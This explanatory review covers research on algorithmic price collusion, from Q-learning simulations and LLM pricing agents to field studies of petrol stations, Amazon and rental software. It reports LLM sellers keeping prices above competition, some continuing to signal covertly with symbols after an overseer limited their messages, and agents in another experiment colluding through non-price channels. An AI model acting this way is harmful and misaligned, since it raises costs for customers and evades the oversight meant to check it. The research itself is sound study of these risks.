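Here α is the learning rate (0.15 in the main experiment) and δ is the weight on the next period's profit relative to this period's (0.95). Suppose the old estimate is 6.00, the seller earns 0.34, and the best entry in the new situation is 6.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03.

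The last term makes punishment possible. Undercutting brings a high profit at once, but if the rival usually responds with a low price, even the best entry in the new situation will be low, which reduces the estimate for undercutting.

In period t, each algorithm charges a random price with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise charges the price with the highest estimate. With β = 0.000004, as in the main experiment, the chance of a random price is 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. The researchers set this exploration schedule beforehand, so the algorithm doesn't compare what it could learn from a random price with the profit it could lose.

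Calvano and colleagues measured the results with a profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopoly. If a kiosk earned $320 a day, its gain would be (320 − 223) / (338 − 223), or about 84%. The simulated sellers' gain averaged 85% over 1,000 runs. Other learning and exploration settings gave gains between 70% and 90%. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. With two sellers, prices most often settled near 1.80, about 22% above the competitive price of 1.47.

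Sellers without memory can't punish rivals, and punishment can't deter sellers that count only the current period's profit. In both cases, the algorithms settled close to the competitive price, which suggests that the high prices in the main experiment depended on punishment.

To test this, the researchers waited until prices had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its own price in the next period. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut left the seller worse off than if it had kept its price high. After a small cut, both sellers went lower still in the next period, which is hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to normal.

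### Collusion or a failure to learn

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes reported in 2022 that Q-learning sellers could settle well above the competitive price even without memory, which they would need in order to collude. Calvano and his co-authors responded with *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). They call collusion genuine if the threat of punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious if the sellers have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

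They trace the difference to how the sellers explored. The sellers in the 2022 work used optimistic initialization, which means they started with profit estimates that were much too high for every price, instead of exploring by charging random prices. Each trial lowered the estimate for the price just tried, so the seller switched to another price that now had a higher estimate. This continued until the estimates matched the profits the seller received, and then it stopped trying other prices.

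*Genuine or Spurious?* compares random exploration with optimistic starting values in a market where the product costs 1 and customers buy from the cheapest seller, paying up to 2. Without memory, sellers that explored randomly almost always ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while sellers with optimistic starting values stayed far above it. The same difference appeared when sellers had memory but gave almost no weight to future profits. Randomly exploring sellers kept prices high only when they had memory and gave future profits enough weight, and in that case they also punished forced price cuts.

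In spurious collusion, a seller gives up on the lower price after too little testing, much as the mug shop gave up on $12 after one unlucky sample. *Genuine or Spurious?* suggests that the high prices in a well-known 2008 experiment arose because exploration faded too quickly for the sellers to learn properly.

Customers pay the same whether collusion is genuine or spurious, but a competitor can profitably break up spurious collusion by trying a lower price. Smarter software for the sellers might also end spurious collusion, though it might make genuine collusion easier to reach.

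Den Boer and colleagues doubt that even the original experiment shows collusion. They reran it with only two prices, few enough that every strategy can be listed. In 41% of 1,000 runs, both sellers settled on the kiosks' rule. In another 2%, they settled on a rule that punishes undercutting forever, and in 4% they always charged the low price. In the remaining 53%, at least one seller could have done better by changing its strategy. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a lot of the high pricing was not sustained by a stable system of punishment.

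They also argue that forcing a price cut can mislead researchers. Suppose kiosk B responds when kiosk A undercuts it, but A ignores any cut by B. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, B cuts too, A loses money, and both prices recover. This looks like collusion, but B could undercut A at any time and gain $30.

Forcing B to cut as well would expose this, which is a good reason to test both sellers. But the example probably doesn't explain away the original result. The two simulated sellers started out identical, so a researcher who always forced the same one to cut would pick the unpunished seller in about half of such pairs. If these pairs were common, many forced cuts would have been profitable, but fewer than 5% were.

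The two sides disagree more in their conclusions than in their figures. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, each seller's strategy was the best response to the other's in only about half of the runs, though the average seller could have gained just 0.2% or so by switching. It is too strong to say that Q-learning learns to collude every time. But the sellers usually punished undercutting, which a mere failure to learn wouldn't explain.

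### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Many firms use a simpler method than Q-learning. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, and charge the price that would earn the most on that curve. The curve often leaves out competitors' prices. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show how this omission can raise prices without any punishment.

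Suppose two firms sell similar phone games that cost nothing to supply, and each firm's daily sales are

100 − 10 × its own price + 5 × the other firm's price

If the firms compete independently, both charge $6.67. A monopolist that owned both games would charge $10 for each. A firm that cuts its price by $1 gains ten sales if the other firm does nothing, but only five if the other cuts by $1 too. If the two prices have always moved together, a firm that ignores its rival will conclude that a $1 cut brings only five extra sales. It will estimate its sales as 100 − 5 × price, which makes $10 seem the most profitable price. Both firms end up charging the monopoly price because each underestimates how sensitive its customers are to its price.

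The firms' prices can move together without coordination. In the model, each firm first tries random prices independently and then follows its own estimates. If both begin well below the competitive price, they raise their prices at about the same time, and the resulting correlation in the data pushes their next estimates up further. Baek and colleagues prove that when two such firms start from the same average price below the competitive level, and vary it only slightly at first, their prices eventually approach the monopoly level. If they start between the competitive and monopoly prices, they stay there.

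This price is above the competitive level, but the firms are not tacitly colluding, because neither would punish the other for undercutting. Hansen and colleagues had found a related effect in bandit algorithms that treated the rival's price as noise.

In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) reach the more reassuring conclusion that prices return to the competitive level if each seller keeps adding random changes to its price and these changes don't shrink over time. The changes stop the two prices from moving closely together, so the sellers learn the true effect of their own prices. If the changes shrink, prices can settle anywhere in a wide range. Wu and Zeevi also find that a seller whose model includes its rivals' prices earns more than one whose model leaves them out. Firms choosing methods for profit would therefore all include them, which also brings back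 competitive prices.

So the high prices last only if firms keep ignoring their rivals and stop experimenting. Online shops can usually see what others charge, but wholesalers that quote prices privately may not. And a firm earning more than it would under competition may not look for a mistake in its model.

### Trading algorithms that hold back

Traders can do something similar, raising their profits by trading less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulate algorithms that have information about an asset's value that the rest of the market lacks.

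Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $10 is worth $11, and that the price rises by $1 for every 9,000 shares they buy between them. For simplicity, they pay the final price for all their shares. If they compete, each buys 3,000 shares, the price rises to $10.67, and each makes $1,000. If each bought only 2,250, the price would stop at $10.50 and each would make $1,125. But either of them could then make about $1,266 by buying 3,375 shares while the other still bought 2,250.

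Dou and colleagues find that algorithms can learn to hold back in two ways. One is a price-trigger strategy, in which the traders buy cautiously until the price moves so far that somebody must have bought too much, then all trade aggressively for a while. This is tacit collusion as economists define it. It requires fairly little noise (price movements caused by unrelated trades), because otherwise the traders can't tell what caused a jump. Goldstein also associated this strategy with low noise in a 2026 presentation at the European Central Bank's annual forum.

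With more noise, the algorithms trade cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn, which the paper calls over-pruning bias. Suppose an algorithm places a large order and unrelated trades move the price against it. Like the mug shop after its unlucky sample, it then stops placing large orders and never corrects the mistake. Good luck has no lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps placing large orders and their average profit falls back. All the algorithms share this bias, so they all end up cautious.

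Anyone who sells to these traders gets $10.50 for a share worth $11, instead of the $10.67 they would have got if the traders had competed. Everyone else also learns less from the market price about what the share is worth.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that a secret agreement requires an agreement and that wrongdoing requires intent. This is a fair point about unlawful agreements, but tacit collusion doesn't require an agreement. The objection is stronger against calling over-pruning "collusion", since there no trader punishes another and they all make the same mistake.

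### The objection from time

Q-learning sellers may need about a million periods to settle. That takes nearly two years if they set a price every minute, and 114 years if they set one every hour. Setting a price every minute is realistic only for a very busy seller, because each period has to be long enough for customers to respond.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle and that a firm could train its algorithm in a simulation beforehand. When they paired trained sellers with unfamiliar partners, however, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to its old level. A tenth of a million periods is still 11 years at one price an hour. Real markets also change in the meantime. When a competitor entered and left the simulated market at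 random, the gain fell below 60%.

Ending exploration sooner speeds up learning but can make collusion less likely. While a rival sets its prices mostly at random, it can't reward or punish a seller's choices, so the seller can't learn to collude. In the two-price market of den Boer and colleagues, the kiosks' rule became stable only after the chance of a random price had fallen below 29%, which took about 12,300 periods. When exploration faded ten times faster, the wait dropped to about 1,230 periods, but the share of runs that ended in collusive strategies fell from 46% to 16%.

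Better algorithms learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses soft actor-critic, which replaces the table with neural networks. Each result also changes the estimates for similar prices, and the algorithm explores more where the best price is less certain. Some pairs of sellers learned to punish undercutting within 50,000 periods, which is 35 days if prices change every minute and nearly six years if they change every hour.

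The faster learning was less reliable. A forced price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of tests. It had been unprofitable in 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so a cut can be unprofitable for reasons other than learned punishment. The average profit gain was about 30%, less than the sellers would have earned by charging random prices in the same range. In the runs where the cut was unprofitable, however, the other seller cut its price in response, and both then returned to higher prices. Where the cut was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent, so a rival would have had little reason to undercut.

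Algorithms that don't punish rivals can reach high prices much sooner. Frick mentions another algorithm that charged high prices whatever its rival did. It reached a profit gain above 80% in around 5,000 periods, or seven months at one price an hour. Baek and colleagues simulated 801 Boston rentals, each with a separate seller who ignored the other sellers. After 10 or 50 periods of exploration, typical rents passed the competitive level within five more periods, and most of the rise happened within 50.

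The time needed for learning is therefore a strong reason to doubt that shops will reach genuine collusion if their algorithms start from scratch and change prices hourly. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that firms whose models ignore their rivals will arrive at high prices. The objection may not hold in financial markets, where a million periods take less than 12 days at one per second.

### Who pays for the exploration

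A Q-learning seller using the exploration schedule of Calvano and colleagues charges about 250,000 random prices in total (1/β). At one price an hour, that is more than 28 years of random pricing. The range of prices the deployer allows determines whether the seller or its customers lose money from this.

In the original experiment, nearly all the available prices were above the competitive level. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that random pricing in that range gives an average price of 1.70, compared with 1.47 under competition. In the kiosk example, random pricing would earn each owner about $280 a day before the algorithm had learned anything, compared with $223 under competition, because customers would pay higher prices. If the range were centered on the competitive price, random pricing would earn each owner only about $172 a day, so the owners would lose money compared with competition.

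An owner who bears that cost may never recover it. With δ = 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to the total value of its profits. If the seller sets one price an hour, profits after the first week hardly matter to it, so it would not give up years of profit to collude later. A more patient firm might, but when den Boer and colleagues raised δ towards 1 in their two-price market, collusive strategies disappeared, probably because the estimates had to grow too much before exploration faded.

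Exploration can also benefit customers. Suppose the two phone-game firms have drifted up to $10 by ignoring each other, and then start varying their prices at random indefinitely, typically by about 50 cents. This costs each firm 10 × 0.5², or $2.50 a day, by Wu and Zeevi's formula. If the experiments bring prices back to the competitive level, each firm's revenue also falls from $500 a day to about $444, and the price its customers pay falls by a third.

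## Language-model pricing agents in simulated markets

Q-learning sellers take so long to settle partly because they have to learn from scratch that a higher price usually means fewer sales. A language model has already learned this from its training text, along with a good deal about rivals and price wars.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, began by testing how quickly GPT-4 could learn to price a product that had no competitor. In all three runs, it got close to the most profitable price within 100 periods. With one price set per hour, that would take about four days, whereas Q-learning could take over a century. This mostly removes the objection that learning takes too long, but it doesn't show that several such agents will keep prices high when they compete.

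### Two GPT-4 sellers and the fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues then put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. Each unit costs the seller 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. In each of 300 periods, an agent receives both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It then writes new notes and sets a price. Nobody tells it how demand works or that its competitor is software, and the agents can communicate only through prices.

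The experiment used two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore. Prompt 1 added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". Prompt 2 instead allowed risky experiments and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With prompt 2, the average over the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Prompt 1 led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits close to a monopoly's. The hint about lower prices added no new information, because agents with prompt 1 answered correctly every time they were asked about it. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the prompt 1 experiment with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79.

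The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. But a model's stated reasons may not determine its price, so Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and had it set its price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on a product that costs $1. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

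Four cents is small compared with the 22 cents by which prices exceeded the competitive level even under prompt 2, so worry about price wars is probably only part of the explanation. The price wars were also mild. With prompt 1, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other typically cut by about 1 cent in the next period, and eventually by about 2 cents if the first cut lasted. If both agents were charging the monopoly price and one permanently cut its price by 20 cents, these estimates imply that its rival would cut by only 4 cents and the agent that cut first would earn about 15% more.

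This average could hide harsher reactions to large price cuts. But if it is roughly right, the agents were avoiding a price war even though their rivals would have responded only weakly to a cut. That is closer to spurious collusion, in which sellers overlook a profitable price cut, than to genuine collusion. Fish and colleagues call both "algorithmic collusion".

### What an agent sees matters more than how it answers

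Bichler and colleagues tested language models in a market where high prices should be harder to sustain. The products are identical, so the seller with the lowest price gets every customer, and sellers tied for the lowest price share them. In the prices shown to the model, a unit costs the seller €2 and customers will pay up to €7.20. With two sellers choosing from prices 26 cents apart, competition should leave the price at €2.52 or less.

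They deployed the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, in two main ways. A "history agent" receives the raw record of recent periods, including its rival's prices, and posts one price each period. A "summary agent" receives only a summary of how its own prices have performed, and sets probabilities for its prices every 25 or 50 periods.

Customers would pay up to €5.20 above cost. They kept 15% of that €5.20 when two history agents competed and 95% when two summary agents competed, which works out to average prices of €6.42 and €2.26.

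The two kinds of agent differ in several ways, so the researchers changed one feature at a time, using the market from the GPT-4 experiment. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when agents gave probabilities instead of a single price. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the raw history with a summary removed roughly half of the excess over the competitive price. Doing both removed more, and when agents had all the features of a summary agent, only 13% of the excess remained. Each version had five runs, and results for some versions varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

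A likely explanation is that a history agent can see its rival follow a price rise, and can keep its own price high while it waits. A summary agent that tries a high price and sells nothing learns only that the price failed, so it lowers its price. The agents' notes fit this explanation. 94% of the history agents' notes contained at least one idea about the rival, such as anchoring or avoiding a price war, compared with 34% of the summary agents' notes.

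### A high anchor and a seller just below it

The results were different when a history agent faced a summary agent that now updated every period. In one run, each agent could see the other's prices. After about 45 periods of low and unstable prices, both moved to the top of the range. The history agent charged €7.20 throughout the last 100 periods, even after being undercut. The summary agent matched that price in two-thirds of those periods and charged 26 cents less in the rest, taking every customer when it did. It earned 66% of the profit.

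In another run, the summary agent couldn't see its rival's price. It still learned from its own sales that high prices worked, because the history agent was keeping prices high. The summary agent usually charged less than the history agent, which occasionally undercut it to win customers back and then returned to a high price. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". The average price was lower, at about €5.20, and the summary agent took 71% of the profit. Hiding rivals' prices therefore doesn't guarantee competition, even though it helped when both sellers were summary agents.

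A learning algorithm can also bring a high price down. In one run, an algorithm with access to its rival's prices kept its own price one or two steps below a history agent's and earned 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods the history agent lowered its price, and both sellers' prices fell to about €3.80.

Adding sellers had mixed effects on prices. In markets with three sellers, prices ended near the competitive level when history and summary agents competed, but averaged about €5.20 when all three were history agents. Four history agents all charged €7.20 from period 74 onwards. Each result comes from a single run of 300 periods, so it is unclear how often these outcomes would occur.

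### Sellers with different aims, data and models

In most of these experiments the sellers run the same model, but real competitors may buy different software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sellers one feature at a time, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to maximize profit over a long horizon settled about 22% above the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one agent had a short horizon, and to about zero when both did. A weaker instruction may not change prices. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, prices stayed at 1.69.

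Limiting one agent's access to its competitor's past prices reduced the excess over the competitive price to 7%, which fits the results of Bichler and colleagues. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning seller reduced it to between 2% and 8%. A difference in model size had almost no effect. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion still settled 21% above the competitive price, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

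Keppo and colleagues also found that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The rise at three sellers partly reflects how the markup is measured, because the competitive price normally falls as sellers are added. The decline with four and five sellers doesn't hold for every model, which makes it less reassuring.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers, with little or no reasoning. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows averages over 20 runs of each market. Profit gain is on the same scale as for the Q-learning sellers, where 100% means monopoly profits.

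| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

With four DeepSeek sellers, prices ended about 13% above the competitive level, close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found with a different DeepSeek model. With four Claude sellers, prices ended about 44% above the competitive level. Anyone who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that four sellers are nearly enough to make prices competitive.

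The GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and many customers bought nothing, not because the sellers competed. Prices were also too high in four of the 20 Gemini markets. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in those four markets all the sellers stayed there, earning less than half of what they would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, but they had failed to explore, since a seller could have earned much more by trying a lower price.

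Mixed markets were not significantly less profitable for sellers on average, although the market with one of each model came close to the competitive outcome. Adding Gemini tended to raise prices, because it opened high and mostly stopped adjusting after about 30 periods. After period 30, a Gemini agent that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time. Gemini gained less from the higher prices than the other models did. When two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents competed, the DeepSeek agents charged about 6 cents less and made more money.

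This looks much like anchor-and-harvest and is further evidence that high prices can last without reliable punishment. The effects of particular mixtures on overall prices are less certain, because none of the two-model results remains statistically significant after Lee corrects for multiple comparisons. The ranking of the models is also unlikely to last, since providers replace them every few months.

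### Messages, pressure and oversight

Unlike the agents above, the five language-model sellers in Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, could message one another. They traded metal with five language-model buyers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices and a trade happens when a buyer's offer is at least as high as a seller's. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer.

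The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without them. The margins of error overlap, but a separate model that read the sellers' plans found more attempts to coordinate when messages were allowed. Total profit was lower with messages, averaging $451 compared with $613 without, apparently because higher asking prices led to fewer trades, though the profit figures are also uncertain.

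Pressure from a boss had a larger effect. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission agents that failed to keep healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. When sellers instead learned that an overseer was reading their messages and that they could lose their license for colluding, it fell to $86.24. With both the threat and the overseer, it was $96.16, so oversight barely lowered the price when the threat was present. After the overseer limited messages to five characters, some sellers kept signalling with symbols such as "↓".

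Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would balance supply and demand, so a price of $96 is not proof of collusion. The chief executive's message also told sellers that management was tracking their average price, which would give each seller a reason to ask for more even if it ignored the others. Still, a deployer who writes a prompt like this could push prices up without meaning to encourage coordination.

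Andon Labs, the company behind the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café, also has a simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending machines. According to Fish and colleagues, models in an experiment the company published in 2026 colluded by communicating through means other than their prices.

### Attempts to bring the prices down

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the two-prompt experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and then tried three remedies. Before any remedy, prompt 1 again led to higher prices than prompt 2, but the effect was weaker than with GPT-4. About 76% of the runs with prompt 1 ended above the competitive price, and the average price with prompt 2 was below it.

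A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages, modelled on the compensation a cartel might have to pay, brought prices close to that level and left no significant difference between the prompts. The charge makes high prices less profitable, so it doesn't depend on the agents obeying an instruction. A regulator of a real market would first have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate in the simulation.

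The third remedy, adding a seller called a random entrant, had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for a market with such an entrant. Lower prices are good for customers in the short run, but this result suggests that the entrant disrupted the agents' pricing rather than just restoring ordinary competition.

Asking a model how it will behave does not replace testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no, although an earlier version of GPT-4 had produced near-monopoly profits in their experiment.

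### Invented customers and no new competitors

The researchers invented the demand in these markets, and some of their choices make high prices easier to reach. In the identical-goods market of Bichler and colleagues, all customers keep buying until the price passes €7.20, so sellers who raise their prices together up to that point lose no sales. The prompt also includes this maximum, which is the monopoly price, so a history agent doesn't have to search for it. This objection applies less to the GPT-4 experiment, where customers leave gradually as prices rise and the stated maximum is at least one and a half times the monopoly price.

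Even there, customers follow the same formula in every period, so they never avoid a shop because it overcharged them last month. Bichler and colleagues add that real sellers have to manage inventory and many products, and don't all change their prices at the same time. These complications could make rivals' behaviour harder to interpret, and high prices therefore harder to sustain, but we can't estimate the size of the effect from the simulations.

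Nearly all of these experiments also fix the number of sellers. If mugs that cost €2 sold for €6.42, other people would probably start selling mugs, and an online shop can list a new product in an afternoon. High prices would be more likely to last at two kiosks in a station where the landlord won't rent out a third kiosk. Garra's entrant suggests that newcomers can bring prices down quickly, but they may not if they use the same software as everyone else, since four history agents held the highest price together.

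## Evidence of algorithmic collusion in real markets, and how the law has answered

US prosecutors reported that one landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting RealPage's pricing software, according to ProPublica. This figure alone is weak evidence of collusion, because rents may have been rising across the city. Field evidence of collusion must rule out changes in costs and demand and show that the software raised prices or margins. It must also show that the rise came from weaker competition, because a landlord who had been charging too little would earn more with better software even with no competitors.

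Pricing software can weaken competition in at least three ways. Algorithms that learn independently may find by trial and error that undercutting competitors is unprofitable, as Q-learning sellers did in simulations. The other two ways don't involve such experimentation. Fast software with fixed rules can respond to every price cut immediately, so no seller gains by cutting. Competitors who share data through one supplier, or follow its advice, may also end up with prices that benefit them as a group.

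### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, and pricing software that learns from its own results became widely available to them in 2017. No public record lists the stations that bought it, so the researchers tried to identify them by looking for sudden changes in the stations' behavior.

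Clark and Ershov describe the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). They tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week that best divided the station's record into two distinct periods. They counted a station as an adopter of algorithmic pricing if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Some probably did so by coincidence, but coincidences would be scattered across the years, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

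An ambitious manager might buy the software and also raise margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) for other reasons. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would, since head offices often help pay for new technology. On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

In the version of their study that Assad, Clark and colleagues circulated in January 2021, margins did not change significantly at stations that adopted the software but had no competitor in their postcode, or where two stations competed and only one adopted it. Where both adopted it, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, which adds €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. If the software had only forecast demand better, the stations without competitors should have gained too.

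Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted pricing algorithms. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Sellers would behave this way if they had learned to punish undercutting.

A year is too short for the kind of learning in the original simulations, though. Stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day shortly before a 2026 reform, according to *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026). At 20 changes a day, a station sets about 7,300 prices a year, whereas the simulated sellers needed about a million periods. Real pricing software starts by training on past data, which could explain the difference. The delay might also have another cause, such as managers taking months to trust the software.

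The size of the effect is uncertain. For markets where both stations adopted, Assad and colleagues estimated in 2020 that margins rose 28%, and in 2021 they estimated 38%. Clark and Ershov gave almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, and Ershov gave 30% for the same markets in a webinar hosted by MSI (2024). The finding that margins rise only if every station adopts has held up better and appears in the published abstract. The brand comparison also has a weakness, because a head office that introduced the software might have changed its pricing policy at the same time.

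The study is good evidence that pricing software raised margins, but much weaker evidence that the software learned to collude by trial and error. The main problem with the second claim is that the researchers couldn't see which software a station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted the product of one supplier, a2i Systems. Two neighboring stations with the same supplier may have had a common adviser, in which case neither had to discover anything by trial and error.

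### Fast rules on Amazon

By 2015, algorithms set prices for about a third of the 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, according to a study by Chen, Mislove and Wilson cited in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025). Many of these programs don't learn. About 27% of the repricing tools available to Amazon sellers are marketed as self-learning, while 44% use simpler methods such as fixed rules, according to a survey cited in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025).

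Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* tracks prices after sellers adopted automated pricing tools. At first, these sellers cut their own prices by about 17%, and prices across the market fell by nearly 10%. Some suppliers of the tools then added a "resetting" rule. If two shops have undercut each other from $12 to $9 for the same mug, the rule returns one shop's price to $12, perhaps overnight, to encourage the other shop to raise its price too. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted such a rule. If one market went through both average changes, the price of a $10 mug would fall to $9.03 and then rise to about $10.06. Musolff found that these price cycles were still rare.

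A program with a fixed rule resets by raising its price, and it will do so again the next day whether or not anyone followed. Resetting resembles an experiment because it shows who follows an increase, but if anyone learned from the results, it was probably the company that designed the rule.

Speed can raise prices even without resets. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, point out that software lets a firm commit to a reaction in advance. Suppose a shop sets its price once a day, and its competitor's program responds within minutes by charging 10 cents less. The slow shop gains little by cutting from $12 to $10, because the program will go to $9.90. It may as well stay at $12, and the fast seller then charges $11.90. Both prices stay high, though the sellers have no agreement and the fast one isn't cooperating.

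The people who configure these rules also respond to how the software presents the choices. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, had participants build pricing rules on a dashboard like those sold to Amazon sellers. The rules competed in pairs for 50 periods, and the cheaper seller made the sale. Most of the added features, including a warning about price wars, raised prices. Prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, and adding advice from a language model did not raise them further. When language models built the rules, those with reasoning ended up with substantially higher prices than people did, while those without it ended up with low prices.

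Algorithms don't always raise prices. Zhao and Berman's *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) examines sellers whose software also bids for advertising, and finds evidence from Amazon that this may lower prices. If the programs learn to bid less against each other, sellers spend less on advertising and can charge less.

### Rents and a common adviser

RealPage's software recommends rents to competing landlords and has drawn on confidential data from many of them. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied apartment buildings in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used sources such as old industry surveys and press releases to identify which managers had the software, so they knew which product each manager had, unlike the researchers in Germany.

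Some of the effect was better pricing. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings without it. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. A landlord who reacts quickly to the market would do both.

In neighborhoods where many buildings used the same software, rents were higher and occupancy was lower. This is evidence of coordination, because faster reactions alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Higher costs in those neighborhoods could produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. They then compared the assumption that each landlord using the software maximizes its own profit with the assumption that users of the same software maximize their joint profit.

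Before RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017, the joint-profit assumption fitted better for users of each of the two leading products. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant sign of coordination between users of different products. That points to a common adviser, because a program that learned independently to avoid price wars would have reason to avoid them regardless of which software its neighbors used. Calder-Wang and Kim stress that their test does not show how the coordination arose or whether it was legal.

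Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimated the extra cost to renters at $25 per apartment a month in their paper of 18 February 2026, but at $53 in slides they presented six days later. President Biden's economic advisers had estimated $70, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs of Pricing*. With about 4.2 million apartments affected, $25 a month comes to nearly $1.3 billion a year and $53 to about $2.7 billion.

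The effect may be modest because landlords with few vacancies put little competitive pressure on each other to begin with, so they have less to gain from coordinating. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, in an article published by PYMNTS, observe that a nearly full building can't take in many tenants who leave a more expensive neighbor. Sharing data can also change rents without any collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to distinguish the effects of information sharing from those of collusion.

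### Do algorithms collude more than people?

Petrol stations and landlords colluded long before they had software, so pricing programs should be compared with human sellers. Werner had people and Q-learning programs that were already trained compete in the same simple market, where 60 customers buy from the cheapest seller and will pay up to 4. With two sellers, markets with only programs were more collusive than markets with only people, while a program and a person charged about the same prices as two people. With three sellers, replacing one person with a program made the market more competitive. Prices could be higher than in markets with only people when most sellers were programs, especially if the people were inexperienced.

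*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) let participants choose whether a program set prices, a choice the earlier participants did not have. It used the same market and a program that had already learned to charge 4, drop to 1 when undercut, and then return to 4. This strategy made undercutting the program unprofitable.

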